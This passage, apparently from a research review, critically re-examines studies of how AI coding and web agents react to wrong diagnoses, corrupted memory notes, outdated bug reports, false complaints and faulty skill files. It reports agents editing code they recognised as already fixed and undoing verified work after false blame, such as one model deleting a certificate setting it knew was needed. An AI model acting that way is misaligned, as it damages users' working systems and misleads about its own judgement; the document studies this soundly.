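| SFT | 34 | 11 | 1 |
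| SFT + RL | 28 | 5 | 3 |

Supervised fine-tuning had a visible effect, but after reinforcement learning the agents solved only one more episode than the untrained agents. The agents also keep their memories between episodes on the same problem, so the 11 repairs may come from only a few problems.

An agent that ignored the earlier work and started again would also repair some wrong answers, but it would spoil some right ones. The single corruption after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this rarely happened. However, Wang and colleagues calculate the rates over all 150 episodes, not just those in which an agent received a right answer, so the count may be low partly because there were few right answers to spoil.

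### Corrupted memories

For the memory test, Wang and colleagues used 30 of the 451 questions in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tests what agents remember from earlier work on websites. The models were the Qwen3.5-9B versions trained on WebShop, and each answered every question three times. They received either no memory note, a correct note containing the answer, or a note with one false detail that led to a wrong answer. They could also search an archive of the original records. The table gives the number of right answers out of 90.

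| Model | No note | Correct note | Corrupted note | Corrupted − No note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19 | 86 | 9 | −10 |
| SFT | 26 | 83 | 13 | −13 |
| SFT + RL | 23 | 85 | 12 | −11 |

Training did not improve robustness to corrupted memory under the definition that Wang and colleagues apply to workflows, although they conclude that it did. That definition is the difference between the scores with no note and with a corrupted note. The difference was 11 points before training, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after both stages. Scores with a corrupted note rose by three or four answers, but scores with no note rose by at least as much.

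The model's use of the archive changed more clearly. Before training, it searched the archive in 65 of the 90 runs with a correct note and 59 of those with a corrupted one. After both training stages, it searched in 60 runs with a correct note and 67 with a corrupted one, so it now searched more often when the note was corrupted. Whenever the model answered correctly despite a corrupted note, it had searched the archive.

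Searching usually didn't lead to a correct answer, though. After both stages of training, the model searched in 67 runs with a corrupted note and answered correctly in only 12 of them. This was probably largely because the answers were hard to find. With no note, the untrained model searched the archive every time and got only 19 of the 90 answers right.

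## Wrong diagnoses in code repair

People who ask a model to fix a program often say what they think is wrong with it. This diagnosis is advice, because the goal is a working program, and test cases can show whether the program works. Jaiswal and colleagues compared correct and wrong diagnoses on 538 faulty Python programs, each meant to solve a small algorithmic problem.

Five models each tried to repair every program with a correct diagnosis, with a wrong one, and with none. The correct diagnosis explained how to fix the fault, and the wrong one told the model what to change in a part of the program that was already correct. Without a diagnosis, the model was only asked to find and correct any logical errors. The models had one attempt each time and could not run the program. A repair succeeded if the repaired program passed all its tests.

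### A misspelled method name

One of the programs moves a walker around a grid. At each point the walker tries to turn left, go ahead or turn right, in that order, and turns back if it can do none of these. The code for turning back is in a method, a named block of code that the rest of the program can call. The method is named `to_backt`, but the program tries to call it as `to_back`, so the program crashes whenever the walker has to turn back.

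The wrong diagnosis places the bug in `to_right`, the method for right turns, which worked. It includes an instruction to change what happens when the walker is facing left, so that its vertical position goes up by 2 instead of down and it keeps facing left. The table shows how Qwen3-Coder's repairs did on the program's 99 tests.

| Diagnosis | Passed | Wrong output | Stopped with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
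| Correct | 30 | 22 | 47 |
| Wrong | 5 | 1 | 93 |
| None | 30 | 22 | 47 |

With the wrong diagnosis, Qwen3-Coder edited `to_right` and left the misspelling alone. It changed the vertical position as told but departed from the instruction by turning the walker to face down. The correct diagnosis gave the same result as no diagnosis, so the model probably found the misspelling without help. The program still had another error, and all three repairs count as failures in the study's totals. The totals therefore don't show that the wrong diagnosis led to 25 fewer passing tests.

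### How much harm did the wrong diagnoses do?

Jaiswal and colleagues count the programs that each model repaired with both diagnoses, with only the correct one, with only the wrong one, and with neither. Adding the first two counts gives the total repaired with the correct diagnosis, and adding the first and third gives the total repaired with the wrong one.

| Model | Both | Correct only | Wrong only | Neither | Total, correct | Total, wrong |
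|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 450 | 68 | 9 | 11 | 518 | 459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 310 | 175 | 13 | 40 | 485 | 323 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 279 | 118 | 34 | 107 | 397 | 313 |
| GLM-5 | 279 | 187 | 23 | 49 | 466 | 302 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 337 | 147 | 16 | 38 | 484 | 353 |

McNemar's test uses only the programs where the two conditions gave different results, and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if neither condition were better. For all five models, the split is very unlikely to be due to chance. The printed test statistics don't quite match the stated formula, but recalculating them leads to the same conclusion.

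Jaiswal and colleagues go too far in treating the "correct only" column as a count of blind obedience. A model that ignored the wrong diagnosis but couldn't find the bug unaided would also be counted there, because the correct diagnosis practically supplies the fix.

Comparing a wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis is fairer, but the evidence from that comparison is much weaker. In the caption of their results chart, Jaiswal and colleagues say the wrong diagnosis took scores below the no-diagnosis level for the three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose parameters anyone can download. The caption doesn't include this result for GPT-5.3 Codex or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers did not apply McNemar's test to this comparison. The no-diagnosis prompt also told the model to check the program's logic, edge cases and input limits, which is useful advice that the wrong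 diagnoses didn't include.

In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a test of repairing security flaws, the three best models repaired an average of 46.3 flaws when given no location, 54.3 with a precise location and 42.7 with an imprecise one. The imprecise location therefore caused only 3.6 of the 11.6-repair gap between precise and imprecise guidance, and the rest came from the precise location's help. The harm may be a different share of the gap in Jaiswal and colleagues' programs, because an imprecise location is probably a milder error than blaming the wrong method. Their correct diagnoses may also have helped more than a location would, since *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) found that telling agents the cause of a bug can improve repairs beyond what the location alone achieves.

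False comments in the code are less direct, since a comment describes the program without asking for a change. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models trained to fix bugs did the same or slightly worse when the comments described what the faulty code did. Such comments can make the fault look intended.

### Do models know that the diagnosis is wrong?

Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether each wrong diagnosis identified the real cause, and the models overwhelmingly answered no. The researchers conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. They cite McNemar's test, but it doesn't support this conclusion because it compares one set of repairs with another, not repairs with judgements.

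The judging question also covered only wrong diagnoses, so a model that called every diagnosis incorrect would have got a perfect score. Including the correct diagnoses would have shown whether the models could tell them from the wrong ones.

Even if the models could recognise that a diagnosis was wrong, they may not have done so while making the repair. Judging the diagnosis and repairing the code were separate requests. Reasoning was off for four of the models and low for GPT-5.3 Codex, so they had little or no room to check the diagnosis before they started writing code.

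The software that ran the experiment also kept only the code from each reply, so a model could not usefully object or ask a question. The wrong diagnoses included an instruction to make a particular edit, and a programmer who asks for a specific edit may want it made even if the model disagrees with the reason. In the grid program, a model that made the requested edit and also corrected the misspelling would still have failed, because the requested edit broke right turns.

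Jaiswal and colleagues also report that more reasoning doesn't help, but their experiment can't show whether it helps a model reject a wrong diagnosis, because they gave the models no diagnosis. They tried up to three levels of reasoning on 100 programs, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Most of the models used up the limit on reasoning before they produced any code, and a reply without code failed every test, so the result mostly shows that the limit was too low. *CodeCrash* (2025), which tests whether models can work out what a program does despite misleading comments and hints, found reasoning models more robust, though a plausible wrong hint could triple the length of their reasoning.

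### Repeated wrong diagnoses

Jaiswal and colleagues also gave each model up to five more attempts at each program it had failed to repair when given no diagnosis, showing it a failing test each time. Most of the successes came in the first two of these attempts.

The next experiment added a new wrong diagnosis to every try. It used only programs that the first wrong diagnosis had left with more failing tests than before. GPT-5.1 Codex wrote the new diagnoses from the current code without seeing any test results. The models did not get better at escaping with more tries, which Jaiswal and colleagues call sustained obedience.

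However, a model is counted as obedient if any test still fails after the fifth try, or if it runs out of tokens, whether or not it followed the diagnosis. For example, in one of Qwen3-Coder's runs, the program reads a string of letters and has to print "First" or "Second".

| Try | What the diagnosis asked for | What the model did | Tests passed, of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repair | Change how the program checks for an even length | Rewrote the program and added a special case for three letters | 25 |
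| 1 | Remove the special case | Removed it | 90 |
| 2 | Make the loop cover every position | Changed nothing | 90 |
| 3 | Include the first and last positions | Changed nothing | 90 |
| 4 | Use the string's length to decide the result | Added the length to the formula | 13 |
| 5 | Include the first and last positions | Restored the old formula and left the loop alone | 90 |

The study counts this run as obedience, although the model ignored three of the last four diagnoses. The diagnosis in try 1 was not wrong, since following it removed a mistake that the model had just introduced, and 65 more tests passed.

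In the last experiment, the models got five tries to repair the programs damaged in this way, this time without any diagnoses. Most of the programs stayed broken, and Jaiswal and colleagues call this damage irrecoverable. They attribute the low recovery rate to the damaged starting point, but the experiment included only programs that a model had repeatedly failed to repair, which were probably harder to repair than the others from any starting point. The damage is also irrecoverable only if nobody kept a copy of the original program.

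### Agents that can run tests

A model that can run the program has a better chance of catching a wrong diagnosis. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent, which had seen the correct fix, wrote plausible suggestions that pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. The suggestions were worded as opinions ("I think the issue is in..."), and the agents being tested were free to disagree. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

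| Model | Verified, original | Verified, misled | Pro, original | Pro, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 48.0 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, by 7 to 17 points. This is better evidence of harm than the totals in Jaiswal and colleagues' study, because the baseline is the ordinary bug report, not one that contains the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the false suggestion replaced any suggestion the original reporter had made, so part of the drop may come from losing a useful hint.

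Agents could run tests, which limited the damage from false suggestions. Even when Wu and colleagues told them always to follow the false suggestion, the agents still solved 50 to 61 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. A general warning about misleading suggestions did little on this benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.9 per cent of its original score without the warning and 11.1 per cent with it.

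Wu and colleagues also used a language model to find and classify the cases across all their tests where agents had followed a bad suggestion. Depending on the model, agents appeared to accept the suggestion without examining it in 54 to 89 per cent of these cases, and expressed doubt but complied anyway in only 2 to 19 per cent. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) likewise found that models often accept false premises in a specification without checking them.

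*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which added false explanations to SWE-bench bug reports, has a separate, intermediate category for agents that investigate the code blamed in the explanation but never question the explanation.

### Reports of bugs that are already fixed

The clearest evidence that models can recognise an error but fail to act on it comes from outdated bug reports. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct fixes to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original reports. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though agents could add tests or documentation. The five models tested made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

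Another model read the records of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and noted whether Sonnet had explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. For runs with the plain bug report, the published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers.

| | Left the code alone | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the bug was fixed | 118 | 18 |
| Did not recognise it | 12 | 52 |

The agent changed the code in 13 per cent of the runs where it recognised the situation and in 81 per cent of the runs where it didn't. Most of the unnecessary changes came from a failure to recognise the situation, and only about a quarter came after the agent had recognised it. These numbers are approximate because the model that read the records missed about a quarter of the behaviours that people found in a sample.

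Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instruction. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

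When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 159 of 200 runs but left the code alone in only 131. It must therefore have changed the code in at least 28 runs despite knowing that there was nothing to fix. When the instruction allowed it to do nothing, it recognised that the bug was gone in 162 of 200 runs and left the code alone in 161. This suggests that the agent had read "fix it" as a demand for an edit. The same reading may also explain some of the obedience in Jaiswal and colleagues' study, where code was the only acceptable reply.

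More reasoning had little effect here either. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 61.5 per cent of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8 per cent at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

The permission made both models more likely to wrongly leave code alone when it contained an incorrect fix and still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in 71 per cent of runs with the plain report and 81 per cent with the permission. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77 and 94 per cent.

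In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar contradiction. They asked agents ten times in a row to improve code that was already clean. A keyword search of the 3,000 turns flagged about 600 in which the agent declined, called the code good enough or asked for a concrete goal. The agent edited the code anyway in roughly 170 of them. Some of these are probably false matches, since an agent can call one part of a program good enough and reasonably edit another. The user had also just asked for more changes, so complying was not obviously wrong.

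### Complaints about correct work

A model can also encounter a wrong diagnosis after it has finished a task. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026), an agent did its work correctly, then read in a user's message, a file or project notes that the work had caused a later problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't get the facts that would have settled the question. The best response was to keep the work and ask for more information.

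In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, then deleted it. Three other models given the same evidence kept the setting and asked for it to be checked.

The 14 models damaged their work in between 12.5 per cent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did so in 19.7 per cent of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence in the work's favour. Qwen-3.5-9B, a weaker model, did so in 60 per cent, nearly always after accepting the blame without fully using the evidence. Stronger models therefore fail less often, but a larger share of their failures fit Jaiswal and colleagues' description.

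Mao and colleagues reduced the damage with a rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work. For two models, the share of runs with damage fell from 42 to 13 per cent. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored them all would have done perfectly.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested valid complaints as well, using five Gemini models. In one experiment, the models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then read a complaint that named no failing case and judged again. They reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct "yes" judgements, and their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. A model's judgement of a diagnosis can therefore depend on when someone asks for it, which is another reason not to assume that an answer given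 in a separate request still holds during a repair.

Bui's remedy is to have the model write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it reads the complaint, along with a rule for using this record afterwards. This cut reversals to 1 in 6,130. The timing mattered in a further test on finished reports and calculations, where 75 of 100 complaints were mistaken. The final version was acceptable in 58 cases with no record, 65 when the model wrote the record after reading the complaint and 89 when it wrote it before. When the model wrote the record first, it fixed 23 of the 25 pieces of work that were flawed, compared with 24 without a record.

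Simply telling models to stand firm worked less well than the written record. With that instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports it received during unfinished coding work. With the written record, it attempted a fix for all 11.

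## Faulty and ill-fitting skill files in working agents

Skill files written in good faith can also make agents fail. These failures are harder to study than those caused by planted errors, because nobody knows in advance which line of the file is wrong, or whether any line is.

A skill file has a description and instructions, and can also include scripts and templates. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of a skill for building applications that search documents before they answer. The skill's steps are to inspect the project, install certain packages, add the search code in a particular place, then run every test and fix all failures before stopping.

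An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which operates the agent's tools and decides what enters its input. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), agents now commonly have a library of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to the task, so a model reads descriptions of many files it never opens.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared agents with and without skill libraries in 5,832 runs. The agents were MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in a different harness. The 486 tasks were 94 questions from OfficeQA-Pro about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits from SpreadsheetBench. Each agent attempted every task once with no skills and once with each of three libraries, which language models had written after an analysis of the agent's earlier failures.

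A regression is a task that the agent solved without skills but failed with them, and a residual failure is one that it failed both times. These totals for the 4,374 runs with a library come from the published pass rates.

| | Solved with the library | Failed with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without skills | 2,520 | 324 (regressions) |
| Failed without skills | 553 (gains) | 977 (residual failures) |

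With a library, the agents failed 11 per cent of the tasks they had solved without one, and solved 36 per cent of those they had failed. These regressions cancelled 59 per cent of the gains and occurred in all 18 combinations of agent, library and test.

The skill files probably didn't cause all 324 regressions, because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once and agents' results vary from run to run. GPT-5.4-mini's results give a rough idea of how much they vary. The model opened a skill file on at most 1 per cent of the spreadsheet tasks, yet between 51 and 57 of its 392 results changed with each library, with almost as many regressions as gains. The skill descriptions may have had some effect, but an agent that never read them could easily have produced the same figures.

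Only three of the 18 combinations showed a net effect clearly beyond chance after correction for multiple comparisons. All three were Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where each library produced 59 to 66 gains and 16 to 20 regressions.

### How a skill file misleads an agent

Tank and Nama compared the records of paired runs and found three ways a library seemed to cause regressions. In one, which they call osmosis, a file can change an agent's behaviour without being opened. One spreadsheet task asked for "the number of the last day" in a list of dates ending on 10 January 2024, and the right answer was 10. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote 10 when it had no skills. With each of the three libraries it wrote 45301, Excel's internal number for that date. It had not opened any skill file, but one skill description mentioned number formats, and the agent's reasoning had turned to formats and serial numbers.

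Tank and Nama argue that chance would not produce the same wrong answer with three separate libraries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared all three runs with the same single run without skills. If the agent writes 45301 three times out of four with or without skills, the chance of one right answer without them and three wrong ones with them is 0.25 × 0.75³, or about one in ten, and this could have happened on any of hundreds of tasks. Repeating the run without skills a few times would have shown whether chance was the explanation. By their criteria, osmosis explains 14 of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and 70 of the 243 on spreadsheets.

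On the Treasury questions, the file's procedure more often overrode the agent's correct reading of the documents. Tank and Nama classified 59 of the 81 regressions this way. One of these questions was how much US spending on public works differed between 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 found 549 and 407 and answered 142. With a skill library, it opened a skill for finding figures in documents, took 949 as the 1934 figure, and subtracted 407 to get 542.

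A procedure can also lead an agent to skip checks it would otherwise have made. Tank and Nama's evidence for this is thin, since they found only three such cases among the 81, and all three also involved a misreading. One question asked for the average growth in spending on the US courts and the slope and intercept of a line fitted to the data. MiniMax-M2.7 got all three numbers right without skills. With one skill library, it started from a wrong growth figure and never reached a checked final answer.

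They also cite 226 spreadsheets that the benchmark's grading program wrongly marked as failures because it couldn't calculate some of Excel's functions. They think this shows that skill files need better checks on the output. But the agents' formulas were correct, so these cases don't show that the agents had skipped anything.

### Two records of agents at work

An audit by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), shows a clearer case of displaced checks. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a relevant skill file and once without, and compared what the agent did at each stage.

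In one task the agent had to write a set of prompt templates and a program to evaluate them. Its work passed all of the benchmark's tests without the skill file, but 80 per cent with it. Zhou and colleagues trace the difference to the file's last step, which was to commit and document the work. The agent treated this step as the end of the job, whereas without the file it had gone on checking.

According to the record, the agent with the skill ran its program several times and its own tests once before stopping, but it left out the further rounds of checking seen in the other run. With one run of each kind, some of the difference could also be chance, but the explanation is plausible because a numbered list suggests that the work is over after the last item.

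The other case is a skill for writing safer shell scripts, which are short programs that run a series of commands. The file includes a template that makes a script stop as soon as something goes wrong. The agent copied it almost word for word and also wrote extra test files, and the share of tests passed rose from 73 to 91 per cent. The auditing software classed most of the skill's effects here as "surface anchoring", its label for harmful copying. But copying a template is a mistake only if the template doesn't fit, and some of the copied lines were the error handling that the task needed.

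### What the harmful files got wrong

Dong and colleagues aimed to collect failures, not measure how often they happen. They started from two existing tests of skill files and searched two public skill-sharing sites for up to five similar files per task. Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the tasks with different files and with none. A run counted as a functional failure if it failed while a run with no skill, or with a different skill, succeeded. It counted as an efficiency regression if both runs succeeded but it used more tokens and more time than the other run, and more than twice as much of at least one.

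This gave 665 candidates. After removing duplicates, doubtful cases and likely errors by the grading programs, the researchers kept 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions. They then read the records and assigned each failure a single cause.

| What went wrong | Cases | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did part of the task incorrectly | 46 | 37 | It gave net exports as a fraction of GDP instead of a percentage |
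| The agent left out part of the task | 36 | 29 | It made the search settings adjustable but not the model settings |
| The output was in the wrong place | 24 | 19 | It put new files outside the folder named in the task |
| The software environment was wrong | 13 | 10 | It tested its work against a newly installed package instead of the project's own copy |
| Preliminary work used up the budget | 4 | 3 | It spent too long on exploration and set-up |
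| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 | 2 | It used a guide to building applications while maintaining a code library |

Only two of the 125 failures came from a description that made an unsuitable skill look suitable. The rest came from files on the right subject, and such files are harder to screen out. In the case of the missing model settings, the skill's example showed only how to adjust the document search. The task explicitly asked for model settings too, but the agent copied the example's list as if it were complete.

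These shares describe the collection, not the risk of using a skill. They also combine 38 functional failures where the agent succeeded with no skill and 87 where it succeeded with a different skill. When a failure appeared in both comparisons, Dong and colleagues kept the one with no skill, so the agent probably failed many of those 87 tasks without a skill too. Tank and Nama would call these residual failures. In such cases, the file may have been less useful than another one without doing any harm.

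In the largest group of efficiency regressions, 67 of 182, the skill led the agent to test, rebuild or go through checklists far more than the task required. Another 43 were inefficient only because the skill file was long and the model had to reread it at every step. Zhou and colleagues found similar waste with a skill for financial models, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 use 6.8 times as many tokens for the same test results. Most of the extra tokens went to reading beforehand and checks afterwards.

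### When the skill is right and other text is wrong

An agent that is too quick to depart from its instructions will make mistakes when the instructions are sound. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, the source of the vegan tiramisu example, tests this with a benchmark called SourceClash. It has 1,271 cases from ten fields, including law, finance and medicine, with five versions of each case, for a total of 6,355 prompts. In one case, the skill permits a software release only if the tests pass and the release can be undone, while the retrieved text supports going ahead despite failing tests. The prompts include an instruction to follow the skill and reject anything that conflicts with it, so the skill works as a task rule.

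The table gives the average share of valid answers from nine models.

| What the prompt contained | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Skill and text that repeats its rule | 78.2 |
| Skill and compatible text with an extra detail | 72.8 |
| Skill alone | 32.7 |
| Skill and conflicting text | 25.7 |
| Neutral text and no skill | 1.4 |

Conflicting text lowered the score by only 7 points compared with the skill alone, which is the fairer baseline. The researchers emphasise the gap of about 50 points between supportive and conflicting text, but most of that gap comes from the help that supportive text gives. Similarly, in tests of code repair, a wrong diagnosis looks more harmful when it is compared with a correct one.

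The average drop came mostly from the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which scored between 9.5 and 24.8 points lower with conflicting text than with the skill alone. The scores of the other five, which include GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, changed by at most 2.4 points in either direction. This is good evidence that nearby text can pull small models away from a correct procedure, but there is little evidence that it does so to larger ones.

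The marking scheme may exaggerate the damage even for small models. An answer had to contain certain phrases and avoid others, and in the tiramisu case one forbidden phrase was "mascarpone cheese". A reply that told the cook to replace the mascarpone cheese with something vegan would therefore fail. The scheme's marks matched human judgments on 91 per cent of 300 sampled answers, but this kind of marking error should be most common when the retrieved text contains the forbidden phrase. The low score with the skill alone also suggests that the scheme was strict about wording.

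For four of the open models, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred valid answers to invalid ones as it wrote. This preference usually differed most between supportive and conflicting text within the first few tokens of the reply, before the model could have written much of a justification. The researchers switched off reasoning for the Qwen3 models, and a model that weighed the two texts before answering might do better.

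Trusting whichever text is more specific to the task would protect a model from an ill-fitting skill file but lead it to wrong answers here. Training a model to resist bad workflows could have the same drawback if the model learns to distrust procedures in general.

### How much skill files help

Skill files help on balance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-selected skill files. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and software engineering, at 9.7 and 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that training already covers those two subjects well.

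An ordinary skill file probably helps less than this, because Li and colleagues raised the average by rejecting tasks on which skills made no measurable difference when they built the test. The quality of the files matters too. When three of the agents wrote their own skill files before starting work, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, partly because some of the files contained confidently stated errors.

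Skill files can also cause large losses on particular tasks even when the average result is good. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of SkillsBench the files lowered the score on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. Such drops occurred where the model already did well and the file introduced conflicting guidance. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the average gain was only 0.3 points, but the agent had passed at least 90 per cent of the tests on 37 of the 49 tasks without help, so there was little room for improvement.

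Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied why skill files help. They chose tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and had a language model turn the records of earlier runs into skill files. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9 per cent of the time with a skill file and 59.1 per cent without one, a difference that could be due to chance. They succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time when given tidied-up records of the same runs instead of a skill file.

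Jiang and colleagues tested two agents on three benchmarks, using skill files made from earlier runs. In all six pairings, files made from five successful runs raised the success rate by 11 to 29 points, and files made only from failed runs lowered it by 2 to 11. The gains are partly due to the experiment's design, because the earlier runs were attempts at the same tasks and a file made from successes could contain much of the solution. Anyone who generates skill files automatically from an agent's mistakes risks making the agent less successful.

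A language model then judged how each file had affected the agent's work. In 65.7 per cent of cases, the file mainly contributed a usable procedure, such as an order of steps, a choice of tools or a plan for checking the result. It supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5 per cent of cases.

One task was to speed up an online shop's checkout, which fetches the customer's details, the shop's settings and the customer's profile. The profile request can't start until the customer's details arrive. An agent working from records of earlier runs waited for both the details and the settings before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The skill file's advice was to start each request as soon as the data it needs is ready. The agent with that file requested the profile without waiting for the settings, and the checkout took about 711 milliseconds.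 A capable model already knows how to do this, so the file mostly helped by getting the model to do it at the right moment.

Skill files also cut failures caused by a badly set-up environment from 5.3 per cent of runs to 0.2 per cent. But agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10 per cent of the runs with a skill file. If the benefit comes mainly from following a fixed course, an agent that stops to question every step may lose some of that benefit.

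In robot tests reported in *HexaShell* (2026), several skill files helped because they contained a fact about the task that the agent had not worked out. But a skill file for making toast included advice against passing slices from one robot arm to the other, which backfired in three cluttered layouts. There, the agent with the skill carried each slice with one arm and lost one, while the agent without it passed the slices across and succeeded.

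### Writing a skill file that is safer when it is wrong

Most of the advice on this comes from examining failures, and the researchers have seldom tested it. Zhou and colleagues recommend describing what a correct result looks like instead of how to produce it. Tank and Nama would include specific help with finding and reading the right inputs, and output checks that the agent can run. Dong and colleagues want authors to separate requirements from examples and defaults, and want harnesses to protect any file locations that the task specifies. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) adds that a skill file should state which cases it does not cover, list the software it needs and how to confirm that the software is ready, and explain how to recover when a step fails.

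The furniture shop's tax rule shows why describing the result can help. Suppose the shop's skill file still contains the faulty instruction to add 20% tax by dividing by 1.2, but also states that adding tax must raise the price. An agent that gets £50 for a £60 chair now has a reason to stop. This check works because it doesn't depend on the faulty step, unlike the check in the bad workflow for counting rearrangements, which repeated the workflow's mistake.

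The same check would miss an outdated tax rate, since multiplying by 1.175 also raises the price. To catch that error, the agent would need to know where the rate came from and when it was last correct, so that it could look up the current one.

Leaving out the procedure is also risky. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes skill files that work for a strong agent because it fills in the unwritten steps, but mislead weaker agents that don't. One such file lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on SpreadsheetBench from 48.0 to 39.5 per cent. Rewriting the files to close the weaker agents' gaps helped both those agents and the strong one. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5 per cent with the original file, and 76.5 and 81.3 per cent with versions adapted for two weaker models. This is some evidence against Zhou and colleagues' advice, at least for steps that an author leaves out because they seem obvious.

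Li and colleagues found that focused skills with at most three modules did better than larger collections. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the main instructions short and moving examples and long checklists into files that the agent opens only when it needs them.

Testing a file with one strong agent is not enough, because a capable agent may work around a defect and so hide it (*SkillSpec*, 2026). Tank and Nama also recommend running the agent with no library, with the descriptions alone, and with the full files, to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the instructions. These comparisons would not show how an agent reacts to an error that nobody has noticed. To test that, an author could put a wrong step into a copy of the file, as Hu and colleagues did with their guide to deduction, and see whether the file's own checks catch it.

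## Sound rules in situations they do not fit

A rule can mislead without containing a mistake. The shop's instruction to multiply prices by 1.175 went wrong only because the tax rate changed. Other rules work nearly all the time but fail in a case their author did not foresee. A careful reader can spot a reversed inference in a guide to logic from the text alone, but to see that one of these rules fails, a model has to notice something about the situation.

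### A tip that stops being true

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), four models played 80 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, the model chose to play against Sam or Alex. In the first 40 rounds, one opponent (say Sam) gave the model a 70 per cent chance of a win, 15 per cent of a tie and 15 per cent of a loss. The odds then reversed, so that Alex was the better choice for the last 40.

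In half of the conditions, the prompt also described the first opponent's skill, for example "Sam is not very good at this game". This was good advice for 40 rounds and bad advice for the next 40. The researchers also switched the models' extended reasoning on or off, making four conditions. The conditions without the description were the baseline.

All four models, among the leading ones in January 2026, adapted poorly to the reversal when they had the description. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid. Gemini 3 Flash adapted better, as did Claude Opus 4.5, which Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt call flexible. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied by model.

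Suppose the model wins 15 per cent of rounds against the worse opponent and loses 70 per cent, the reverse of its odds against the better one. A model that stayed with Sam would then win about 6 of the last 40 rounds, compared with 28 for a model that switched at once. The model that stayed would also get strong evidence of a change fairly soon, because the chance of losing three given rounds in a row to Sam is about 1 in 300 under the old odds and 1 in 3 under the new ones.

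A model can miss that evidence even when no description misleads it. If it gives every past round equal weight and always plays against Sam, it will have won about 34 of 80 rounds by the end, or 42.5 per cent. That looks far better than the 15 per cent that any early rounds against Alex would have suggested. To switch in time, the model has to give recent rounds more weight.

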